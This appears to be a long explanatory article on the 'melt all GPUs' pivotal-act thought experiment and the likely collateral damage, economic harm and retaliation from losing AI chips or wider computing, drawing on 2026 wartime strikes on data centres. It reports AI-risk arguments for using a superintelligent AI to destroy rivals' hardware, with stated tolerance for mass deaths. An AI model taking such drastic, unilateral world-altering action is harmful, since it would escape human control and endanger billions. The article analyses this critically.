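# Collateral damage, economic shock and military retaliation from disabling the world's computing

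## What does it mean to disable the world's computing?

Disabling the world's computing is a thought experiment in the literature on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In its best-known version, every AI chip on Earth stops working at about the same time, so that nobody can keep building more powerful AI. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Google makes a rival kind, the TPU. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centres to train AI models and run them for users.

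Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the example of disabling the world's computing well known. He used it to show how big an action would have to be to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and said he was not advocating it. The effects of such an act on people who rely on computers would depend largely on which computers stop and whether anyone has warning.

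### Pivotal acts

Melting the world's GPUs is an example of a pivotal act, a single deliberate action that ends the danger of anyone building an uncontrolled AI. People usually imagine such an act being done with advanced AI. Arbital, a website that explains the theory of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), instead defines a pivotal act in its entry *Pivotal act* as one that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry dates from 2015, according to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, whose author began to hear people discuss the term only in 2020. The term spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021.

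Arbital keeps the term narrow because people who want to call their own work important will be tempted to stretch it. It excludes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, because neither resolves the alignment problem. It also excludes making a billion dollars on the stock market.

The entry's main illustration is a card game in which AI research is like dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. Changing the aces in the deck from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is very welcome but not pivotal. Arbital's version also includes a joker that permanently keeps every ace from appearing, which it describes as hugely significant but "not necessarily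 good". Destroying the world's AI chips is an attempt to do something like what the joker does.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that such a drastic step is necessary because the first group able to build a dangerous AI would soon be joined by others. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he estimates that five other groups could do the same about two years later, and the leader's caution would not restrain them. If all the powerful groups held back together, they would only gain time, since cheaper hardware and better software would bring the same ability within reach of weaker and weaker groups. Building a modest, safe AI would not help either, because it would not stop a rival from building a dangerous one six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few groups have the ability, one of them has to do something large enough to stop the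 rest. He adds that no weak and harmless AI could do this, because an AI able to stop every rival on Earth could also do enormous damage.

The argument assumes that nobody will learn to control such systems in time and that governments will not restrain the builders by ordinary means. Many people reject these premises. Yudkowsky asserts the figures of two years and five groups without deriving them, but they are not eccentric. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They share much of Yudkowsky's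 worry but propose a treaty in response. The researcher Andrew Critch objects in *"Pivotal act" intentions* that the idea of a pivotal act harms the institutions that espouse it.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act mentions harm to bystanders in a parenthesis attached to one example. The example is preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, which "in the nice case" would be temporary and would cause "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage". An act could fall short of that aim and still be pivotal, and the entry gives no figure for how much damage is acceptable.

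In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would settle for an AI that performed some pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people. He accepts those odds because he expects AI to kill everyone by default. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent, the level that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, has far less reason to tolerate deaths on anything like that scale, and someone who thinks the danger is negligible has none. How much collateral damage is acceptable therefore depends on how large one thinks the risk from AI is, and experts disagree about that risk.

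### Melting all GPUs

In Yudkowsky's example, a group uses a very advanced AI to design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, find the world's GPUs and melt them. Nobody has built anything like this. In *AGI Ruin*, he calls melting the GPUs "a mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop all other AI projects.

He chose an example he does not endorse because every act he considers strong enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that the public will treat as respectable. If he named one he favoured, people would discuss his audacity in naming it. With the GPUs, he can reply that he has no plan to melt them. He concedes that this reply works only because the example overestimates what is needed, and that if nothing smaller would do, melting the GPUs would be the right answer. In online discussions he has said that he has another act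 in mind, one easier to carry out safely and just as far outside the window. Some readers did not find this very reassuring, since it replaces one extreme proposal with another that he has not named.

In those discussions he also called melting all GPUs unrealistic, because the AI doing it would be hard to control. The machines would have to operate all over the Earth's surface, where the AI might mishandle any of countless complications that no designer could list beforehand. They would also have to pick out their targets while sparing people and vital infrastructure. He therefore considers the task needlessly difficult to align, and the precision his example assumes is one of his reasons not to try it.

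It also assumes that the destruction continues. If the machines melted every GPU once and then stopped, factories would make more. Yudkowsky has said that even the loss of all the world's chip factories would not count as pivotal, because people would have rebuilt them a generation later. In his version, the machines keep preventing new clusters until humanity has settled on something better. Any comparison with ordinary computer failures has to account for this, because those failures end when engineers repair the fault or restore a backup, and here the machines would prevent the repair.

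### Three cases

"All GPUs" is a loose phrase, and Yudkowsky sometimes speaks of every GPU in the world and sometimes of "GPU farms", the large data centres. The hardware doesn't clearly separate the two, because the chips in data centres and games machines are related. According to a column from the IEEE Computer Society, GPUs grew steadily more powerful while staying affordable, until researchers began to use them for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Scher and colleagues found no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips, and their draft treaty is instead based on how much computing power a connected group of chips has.

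It helps to separate three cases.

In the narrowest case, **AI-chip loss**, only the AI chips in data centres stop working. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gets an error message but can still buy the ingredients by card. Phones and personal computers could not run the leading models instead. They commonly have 4 to 32 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Illinois' *AI hardware* (2026), and a top language model needs roughly a hundred times as much just to hold its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. All of that memory has to be fast, because the model uses every part of it for every word. Small models that fit on a laptop would still work.

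**All-GPU loss** is the middle case, in which every graphics processor stops working, including those in phones, PCs, cars and medical machines. A phone uses its GPU to draw what appears on the screen, so without one it might still ring, but its owner could not see who was calling. Physically destroying the GPU, for example by melting it, would disable most phones entirely, because their GPU shares a piece of silicon with the main processor.

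**General computing loss**, the widest case, means that most computers and networks stop, whether or not the power grid also fails. It includes general-purpose computing, meaning the ordinary processors (CPUs), storage and networks that run databases, payments, records and control systems. A petrol station, for example, needs electricity to pump fuel and an internet connection to monitor its tanks, take payment and order the next delivery, according to the magazine Science Focus. Without that connection, it may be unable to sell anything even with full tanks and a working power supply.

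Some versions of the idea fall between these cases. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Yudkowsky later spoke of subtly modifying all GPUs so that nobody could train AI on them, though it gives his words only approximately. If that were possible, phone screens would still work, and existing chatbots might keep answering. But ordinary processors can do some of the work of AI chips, only more slowly, and designers could disguise a new AI chip as something else. To prevent these workarounds, an act would have to disable more kinds of computer, and each added kind would stop more of ordinary life.

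Much of the disagreement about how bad this would be comes from writers assuming different cases. Science Focus imagines the whole internet failing. Petrol stations close, supermarkets cannot deliver food, riots break out around the distribution depots, and the army that governments call in also lacks fuel. After a year, a billion people have died from starvation, cold and unrest. This scenario is close to a general loss of computing, and its death toll is part of a story, with no model behind it. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, write that data centres "can likely be shut down without much collateral damage". They are explaining why their draft treaty does not require AI data centres to be far from cities, and they have in mind particular sites that break the rules. Their remark is some evidence that people living next to a data centre would be safe, but little evidence about what would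 follow if every such site shut down at once. The two claims are compatible, but neither can be applied to the other case, and a death toll is close to useless without its assumptions about which machines fail.

### Sudden and orderly loss

The same chips can go out of use in very different ways. In his political proposals, Yudkowsky has argued for an orderly shutdown by law. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to shut down all the large GPU clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, track every GPU sold and make multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. He also said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Yudkowsky (2026)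 explains that he meant force used by states to protect a ban already in place. In his view, force could work only if it were universal and predictable enough for everyone to avoid it. A private attack on one data centre would leave all the others running.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues details how an orderly version might work. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and bring those clusters into monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Training of large new models would stop, but companies could keep running their existing models, and the treaty body could make exceptions for things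 like self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Anyone below the threshold could keep their chips at home.

A chatbot user might hardly notice the change at first. The drafters admit that it would hurt industry and financial markets, and that the benefits of better AI would be lost. They also considered decommissioning the existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder plan partly to preserve the safe uses of AI that people already have.

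Gradual decay, even without a plan, would also be gentler than sudden destruction. In May 2025 the technology news site TechSpot described a thought experiment by the programmer LaurieWired in which the world can no longer make new chips and the existing ones work until they wear out. After thirty years, computing resembles that of the 1970s or 1980s, and people carry data about on storage drives because the modern internet is gone. The games programmer John Carmack replied that more of the world than most people imagine could run on outdated hardware if programmers made efficiency a priority, and that rising prices for scarce computing would push them to do it. His argument depends on programmers having time to rewrite software. A company with years of notice can do that, and one with 120 days can at least move its most urgent work to other machines. After a sudden loss, the old software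 needs chips that no longer exist, and the people who might rewrite it may have lost their own computers. A government that has ordered chips switched off can also allow them back on if a hospital turns out to need them.

The sudden version could do three kinds of harm. People might die, which is usually measured in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the same place and season without the event. The economy would lose the ruined chips and all the business that could not go on without them. Nuclear-armed states might also retaliate, since they and companies under their protection own some of the chips. People who have argued over Yudkowsky's example disagree about whether such states would strike back or give way.

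## Which services depend on AI chips, and which run without them?

The harm from losing only AI chips, the narrowest of the three cases, depends on what the chips were used for. In 2026 most of them ran chatbots, generated code, ranked posts and advertisements, or trained new models. Hospitals, banks, telephone companies and power grids also used them, but mostly for extra tasks added to older systems that run on ordinary processors.

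### What AI chips do that CPUs do not

A CPU has between one and a few hundred cores, each of which can work quickly through a long sequence of varied instructions. A GPU has tens of thousands of simpler cores that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time, as the software company Red Hat explains in a blog post. This suits AI because running a language model consists largely of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on one another's results. Bakita and Anderson's *The Advantage of the GPU as a Real-Time AI Accelerator* compares Nvidia's H100 with a high-end server CPU. The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second of a kind common in AI, about 45 times the CPU's 22 trillion, and it reads its memory about five and a half times as fast.

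Card payments don't need AI chips. When someone buys a coffee, the bank's computer checks that the card is valid, looks up the balance, decides whether to approve the payment and records the new balance. Each step depends on the one before, so thousands of extra cores wouldn't speed up the payment. A bank handles many payments at once, but they can follow different steps, and a GPU is fast only when its cores do the same thing. Medical records systems and telephone switching also consist of short lookups and decisions. A factory controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a limit and opens or closes a valve, which a small, cheap processor can do many times a second.

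CPUs run AI models more slowly than AI chips do, and the gap grows with the number of users. For a single user, the speed is limited by how fast the parameters can be read from memory, and a CPU server would be at best five or six times slower. A company with thousands of users reads the parameters once for many of them together, so arithmetic becomes the limit and the gap moves towards 45 times. The slowdown is less severe for small models. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI on both kinds of chip, points to one small enough to fit in the fast internal memory of a phone's CPU. A hospital could use a model like that to sort letters, but the model would not replace a leading chatbot.

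Buying more CPUs would not quickly fill the gap either. Tom's Hardware reported that in early 2026, makers of ordinary servers could not get enough processors, memory and hard drives to meet demand. A company that moved its AI work to CPUs would compete with banks and hospitals for the same servers.

### How much of the world's computing is AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the equivalent of about 16 million was running. The number of physical chips is lower because the average chip sold is more powerful than an H100. For example, Epoch AI found that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined power of 2 million H100s. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database could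 be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

The stock has grown since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock has grown at the same rate, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 45 to 50 million H100s by December 2026. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply 44 million by July, but they include sites still under construction. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

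Most servers are not AI servers. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that servers with GPUs brought in 52.6 percent of the world's server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. They cost about $170,000 each on average, while a server without any accelerator cost about $13,000. Dividing revenue by price gives roughly half a million GPU servers and four million ordinary ones, so about one in nine has GPUs. This estimate leaves out servers with other kinds of accelerator, such as TPUs, for which the market researchers give no average price.

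Measured by electricity use, AI's share falls in between, at just under a third. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours of that, and the rest went to email, web pages, films, maps, online banking and messages. The division is rough, since some buildings do both kinds of work. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, reports that electricity use rose 50 percent in AI-focused data centres in 2025 and 17 percent in all data centres. Those growth rates imply that AI's share was about a quarter in 2024.

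Some of that computing doesn't serve users directly. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Losing the research half would have stopped the company's experiments, but customers would not have noticed that day.

### Service by service

**Telephone and internet companies** would lose the least. They use AI to answer customers and plan their networks, but CPUs and specialised switching chips carry the calls and data. This could change, because Nvidia and the equipment maker Nokia announced in October 2025 that they would develop mobile base stations containing GPUs. If operators came to rely on these stations, losing every GPU would also cut off phone calls.

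**Banks** could still move money. They use AI to spot fraud and answer customers' questions, but much of the fraud detection doesn't need a separate AI chip. IBM, for example, builds a small AI unit into the main processor of its mainframes so that a bank can check a payment while processing it. A bank that ran its fraud model on GPUs could go back to fixed rules, such as blocking a large purchase in a country the customer has never visited. Service would get worse, because fixed rules catch less fraud and block more honest customers.

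**Hospitals** would work more slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Some move suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list. Other programs draft doctors' notes from recordings of consultations. Without these tools, radiologists would have to find urgent scans another way and doctors would have to write their own notes. Patient records, prescriptions and laboratory results would still be available. A delay in reading a stroke scan can do lasting harm, but hospitals treated strokes without AI until recently, and many still do.

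**Weather forecasters** have an unusually good fallback. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model every day alongside its older model, which simulates the atmosphere's physics on a CPU supercomputer. Losing the AI model would make some forecasts less accurate. Switzerland would fare worse, because its weather service has run its detailed physical model on GPUs since 2016. Without them it would have to use coarser forecasts, which can miss local weather in a single Alpine valley.

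**Logistics companies** mostly plan routes and track parcels on CPUs. They use AI to predict demand and coordinate warehouse robots, but planners could do some of that work with older software, more slowly and with more waste. Bakita and Anderson found in early 2025 that every company permitted to run cars without a safety driver in California used Nvidia GPUs inside the vehicles. Because those GPUs are not data-centre chips, the cars could keep driving after an AI-chip loss, though their makers could no longer train better driving software. An all-GPU loss would stop the cars.

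Control room staff can run **power grids** without AI. Grid companies use it to watch for failing transformers and to fit more electricity through existing lines. The IEA reports that energy companies have adopted AI slowly, mainly because they lack people with digital skills.

If all AI chips stopped at once, power stations would suddenly be producing more electricity than was being used. AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, about as much as New York state at its peak (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A similar drop in demand happened on a smaller scale in July 2024, when a power line fault led about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in northern Virginia to switch to backup supplies together. Frequency and voltage rose, but operators brought them back down without a blackout. Even in normal use, the power drawn by AI sites swings by more than half their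 rated load within a second, and many sites are installing batteries to smooth this out. These examples don't show whether grids could withstand losing tens of gigawatts of demand at once, and a blackout would make an otherwise small harm very large.

**Software maintenance** would slow more than any of these. Existing programs would keep running, but the many programmers who now hand whole tasks to AI would have to write and repair code themselves. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers there with others in Europe. Experienced programmers got slower at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. These results are a poor guide to 2026, since the tools were much weaker then and Italians could get around the block. A programmer in 2026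 may also be responsible for thousands of lines that an AI wrote and no person has read closely.

**Cyber defence** is harder to judge, because attackers would lose AI too. Firewalls and virus scanners mostly run on CPUs and would keep working. Security teams would lose the models that search software for flaws and sort through alarms, but those models also make attacks cheap. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which a freely downloadable model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. Losing such models would slow both sides, but the first months would probably favour attackers, because they would still know about the flaws they had already found and defenders would have to fix them by hand.

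### How the loss could spread

All of this assumes that the AI chips stop and everything around them is left alone. There are three reasons to doubt that.

AI chips often share buildings, power supplies and cooling with ordinary servers, and the companies that own most of the chips also run the cloud services where other businesses keep their records. A chip that simply stopped working would not damage the servers around it, but one that melted might start a fire, and firefighters would cut the power to the building. The IEA expects a single rack of AI servers to draw as much power at its peak as 65 households by 2027, and modern racks have liquid coolant running through them. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took down more than 600 government systems. The fire destroyed fewer than a hundred of them, and operators shut down most of the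 others to protect the equipment. The IEA notes that data centres in conflict zones have also been attacked.

The damage might also reach GPUs outside data centres. The estimates of the chip stock leave these out, as Epoch AI notes for Nvidia's gaming and self-driving chips, so they don't show how many devices would be disabled if all GPUs were lost. In hospitals, losing AI chips would disable the software that flags a stroke patient's brain scan as urgent. Losing all GPUs could prevent the scan itself, because many CT scanners use GPUs to turn X-ray measurements into a picture. Doctors need that scan before they give a stroke patient a drug that dissolves clots, because the drug can kill someone whose stroke comes from bleeding.

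The third problem is that the fallback is often a person, who may have left or be out of practice. In Sweden, for example, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide which images needed a second reader, which reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. If a clinic cut its staff by that much and then lost the AI, it would have enough radiologists to read every image once but not twice, so screening would continue but miss more cancers.

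Skills can fade even where nobody loses a job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When doctors there worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the clinics adopted AI. The study observed ordinary practice and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. If AI use did cause a decline, clinics that lost AI would get worse results than they did before adopting it.

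### What outages of AI services showed

On 10 June 2025, an operating system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network. OpenAI reported that about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak of the outage, which lasted for hours. The outage resembled a small loss of AI chips, because many of OpenAI's GPUs were unreachable while its other computers kept working. Some people could not get their work done, but payments, hospitals and telephones continued to operate.

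Failures of ordinary computing in the same year did more damage. In October 2025 a fault in a database service at one group of Amazon data centres interrupted banks, messaging apps and games. In November a fault at Cloudflare, a company that passes traffic between many websites and their visitors, made ChatGPT unreachable for many people even though nothing was wrong with its chips. AI services depend on general-purpose computing far more than the reverse.

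The June outage is still weak evidence about a permanent loss. It was partial, it ended the same day, and anyone who needed a chatbot urgently could use a rival's. Losing AI chips would disable the rivals too. A short outage also ends before slower effects can build up, such as a backlog of unread scans or unrepaired software.

### Is dependence growing fast enough to matter?

Scher and colleagues write that data centres can probably be shut down without much collateral damage, and most of this evidence fits that claim, at least for sites that do only AI work. None of the services above would stop within a day of losing its AI chips, provided that the power grid kept working and the buildings were intact.

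But use of AI is growing very fast. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, so there is little idle capacity to absorb even a partial loss.

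But use of AI can grow faster than dependence on it. Someone who asks a chatbot ten times as many questions as last year would not be ten times worse off if it disappeared. Dependence grows when an organisation gives up its other way of doing the job, and there is less evidence of that than of growing use. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of firms said they used AI agents at least moderately. The survey covered only firms already using AI, so the share among all firms is lower, and it did not measure how many could go back to working without agents. Jackson worries that when the parts of a system are tightly connected and leave little time to react, an agent that misbehaves can quickly upset the others. The same reasoning applies to agents that suddenly become unavailable.

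As of December 2026, the claim that losing AI chips would be nearly harmless therefore holds up reasonably well for deaths in the first days. It is much weaker for the following months, and wrong for companies whose product is AI. It will probably become less true each year, though more slowly than the growth in chips suggests, because services such as power grids have been slow to adopt AI and still have people who know how to work without it. The IEA's main projection is that AI-focused data centres will use about as much electricity as all other data centres combined by 2030. If hospitals and utilities have let their older procedures lapse by then, the same loss could kill people who would have survived it in 2026.

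## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026?

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres during wars, and the owners never recovered some of the data. The outages of 2025, by contrast, mostly ended when engineers fixed a fault. The attacks came closer than most ordinary outages to a sudden and lasting loss of computing. They mainly disabled ordinary servers in a few places, so they resemble a small, regional loss of general computing more than a loss of AI chips.

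### Iran's strikes on Amazon in March

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March, its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. A drone also damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, apparently by hitting something nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the site, but The Intercept (2026) counts the Bahrain strike among the first deliberate military attacks on private data centres.

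Many banking and food-delivery apps in the UAE stopped working. Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with their own power supplies, so that a failure in one zone should leave the others running. The strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline (Nhamo, 2026, *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road*). A bank that had spread its systems over two zones to survive the loss of one could therefore have lost both. Amazon urged customers to copy their data to other parts of the world. Its UAE sites were still not working normally on 11 March. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, reports that Iranian attacks later in March and in April did more damage in Bahrain.

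On 15 September Amazon announced that it had permanently lost the data customers had stored in one UAE zone and in every Bahrain zone, according to *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*, an explainer from the independent Russian news site Meduza. Six months after the strikes, Amazon was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports permanent losses at two of the three damaged facilities, which may be another way of counting the same sites. The customers who lost data were those who had stored it nowhere else. Amazon said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

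### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September

In late September Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, by Nhamo's count. On 25 September Russia hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data centre belonging to Datagroup, a telecommunications company. Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day a strike on another Kyiv office building forced a data centre belonging to the company Cosmonova to shut down, and several television channels lost their broadcasts (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'*, 2026).

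The two strikes hit similar buildings in the same city a day apart. Datagroup's customers may have noticed nothing, while Cosmonova's went off the air. The comparison is imperfect because the buildings may have suffered different amounts of damage and the claim about Datagroup's services comes from the company itself. But it fits what happened elsewhere in 2026, when having a working copy in another place usually mattered more than the condition of the building.

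Ukraine's government had prepared for such attacks by moving data out of its own buildings and into commercial clouds around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Chatham House describes Amazon's help as crucial to that last-minute move. Ukraine now keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped limit the harm from the September strikes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. Copies abroad can protect records such as those of home ownership from a strike in Kyiv, but they can't keep a Kyiv television channel on the air if its transmission equipment has burned.

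### Ukraine's strikes on Russian companies in October

Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centres in Sasovo on 8 October, in Kaluga on 9 October and in the Vladimir region on 11 October. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with maps, taxis, food delivery, a payment service and a cloud business that stores other companies' data. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, compared it to Uber, Amazon and Google combined. By 22 October Ukraine had also hit a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one belonging to the social network VKontakte. The Sberbank site was still under construction, so most of the disruption probably came from the strikes on Yandex.

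Russians couldn't use Yandex to call a taxi, pay, order a delivery, check their email or get directions. The disruption spread to other companies, including the supermarket chain Magnit and the fast-food chain Vkusno i Tochka, which stored data on Yandex's servers. Major banks, online marketplaces and news sites also had problems. Arbitration courts, which hear commercial disputes in Russia, reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions and lost access to databases. Many businesses relied on the Sasovo site, in which Yandex had invested about $75 million over eleven years, according to Nhamo.

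It is harder to establish whether anyone died because of the outages. The account in Hürriyet Daily News covers banking, shopping, transport and the courts, but does not mention hospitals, health records or deaths. That is little reason to conclude that nobody was harmed, because a report about taxis and payments would not include a patient whose doctor could not open a medical record. Statisticians looking for excess deaths would also have to separate any caused by the outages from those caused by the war.

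After the third strike, Yandex's cloud business switched to emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean the company had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with three of its competitors. It also changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for attacks with drones, missiles and other weapons. New equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source quoted in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Companies expected servers and cloud services to cost more because computing was scarce. Most experts expected repairs to take months or even years.

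Most of the data came back sooner than that. On 10 November Yandex said its engineers had restored access to 97.16 percent of cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). They could not restore the other 2.84 percent because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Yandex has since opened new availability zones and made backups the default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. By 2 December it had restored 99.99 percent of access to files on Yandex Disk, its file storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

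These figures come from Yandex, which has an interest in sounding reliable. They measure access to data, not how much of the burned equipment Yandex has replaced or how well it could cope with another strike. Although the overall loss was under 3 percent, a small company that kept its accounts only on the ruined machines may have lost all its accounts.

The effect on AI research was smaller than people first expected. Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers, which were in the data centres that Ukraine hit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They use Nvidia A100s, American-designed AI chips that Russia would struggle to replace. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the attacks set Russia "far behind in the AI race". But Yandex announced on 26 October that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places,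 according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were still offline, but Yandex planned to use them again to train language models.

If Yandex's account is right, the strikes did almost the opposite of what Yudkowsky imagined. People lost taxis, payments and email because ordinary servers and storage failed, but the AI chips survived. Their survival suggests that attacking the buildings is a poor way to stop AI research, since the owner may be able to move the most valuable machines out of a damaged building and restart elsewhere.

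### Why the effects differed

Yandex regularly practised for the loss of a data centre by shutting down one of its six and moving the work to the other five. Ukraine hit three within four days, and two of them shut down entirely. If all six carried equal loads, losing one would give each remaining centre 20 percent more work, losing two would give each 50 percent more, and losing three would double it. A company can afford to keep a fifth of its capacity idle, but few would pay for twice the machines they need in case they lose half of them.

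Russia made things worse by requiring companies to store data inside the country, which protects the data from foreign governments but keeps every copy within reach of the same enemy. Ukraine was less exposed because it had accepted dependence on foreign companies and allies. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in a war. Klimarev expects many Russian companies to move data abroad, and thinks the authorities may loosen internet controls to limit the damage.

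Amazon's customers had an advantage over Yandex's because Amazon runs data centres on several continents. A company in Dubai could restart its services in Europe using the same cloud tools. But Amazon did not copy every customer's data to another location, so a customer who had paid for storage in only one place could lose everything stored there.

Restoring a service from a backup therefore requires both surviving data and a working computer to run the service. In each of these episodes, working computers were fairly easy to find. Datagroup had other sites, Amazon had other regions, and even Yandex's customers could rent servers from its competitors. If most of the world's computers failed together, a company might have perfect copies of its records and no computer to read them. Yandex's recovery of 97 percent of its customers' data is a poor guide to a worldwide loss of computing, because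 most computers in the country where its engineers were working were intact and server manufacturers abroad were undamaged.

Estimates based on these attacks would overstate the harm from losing only AI chips, because the attacks ruined ordinary servers and storage, which would keep working in that case.

### Retaliation

Russia and Ukraine each presented their attacks as a response to the other's. Ukraine hit Yandex about two weeks after Russia's September strikes. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine "always responds in kind" and noted that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres. Ukraine was less open about its exact targets. The Sasovo data centre occupies part of a machine-tool plant, and Nhamo says it is unclear whether Ukraine was aiming at the computers or the factory. Ukraine might have hit Yandex once while aiming at something else, but it is hard to believe that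 it did so three times in four days.

According to SMEX, civil society groups reported that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, including one with reported links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. The project is now reportedly under review, and insurance in the region costs more. A threat can therefore slow the building of AI data centres even if nobody carries it out.

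None of this led to nuclear war, even though Ukraine disabled much of the most important technology company in Russia, which has one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals. That is only limited reassurance about attacks on a country at peace, because Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting for more than four years. Russia had bombed Ukraine's power grid and Ukraine had burned Russian oil refineries, so data centres were one more kind of target. Russia also knew who had attacked it and roughly what to expect next, which a government at peace that lost all its AI chips overnight would not. It is also hard to tell how much of the later violence the attacks on data centres caused, since the two sides would have kept bombing each other anyway.

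### The law on data centres as military targets

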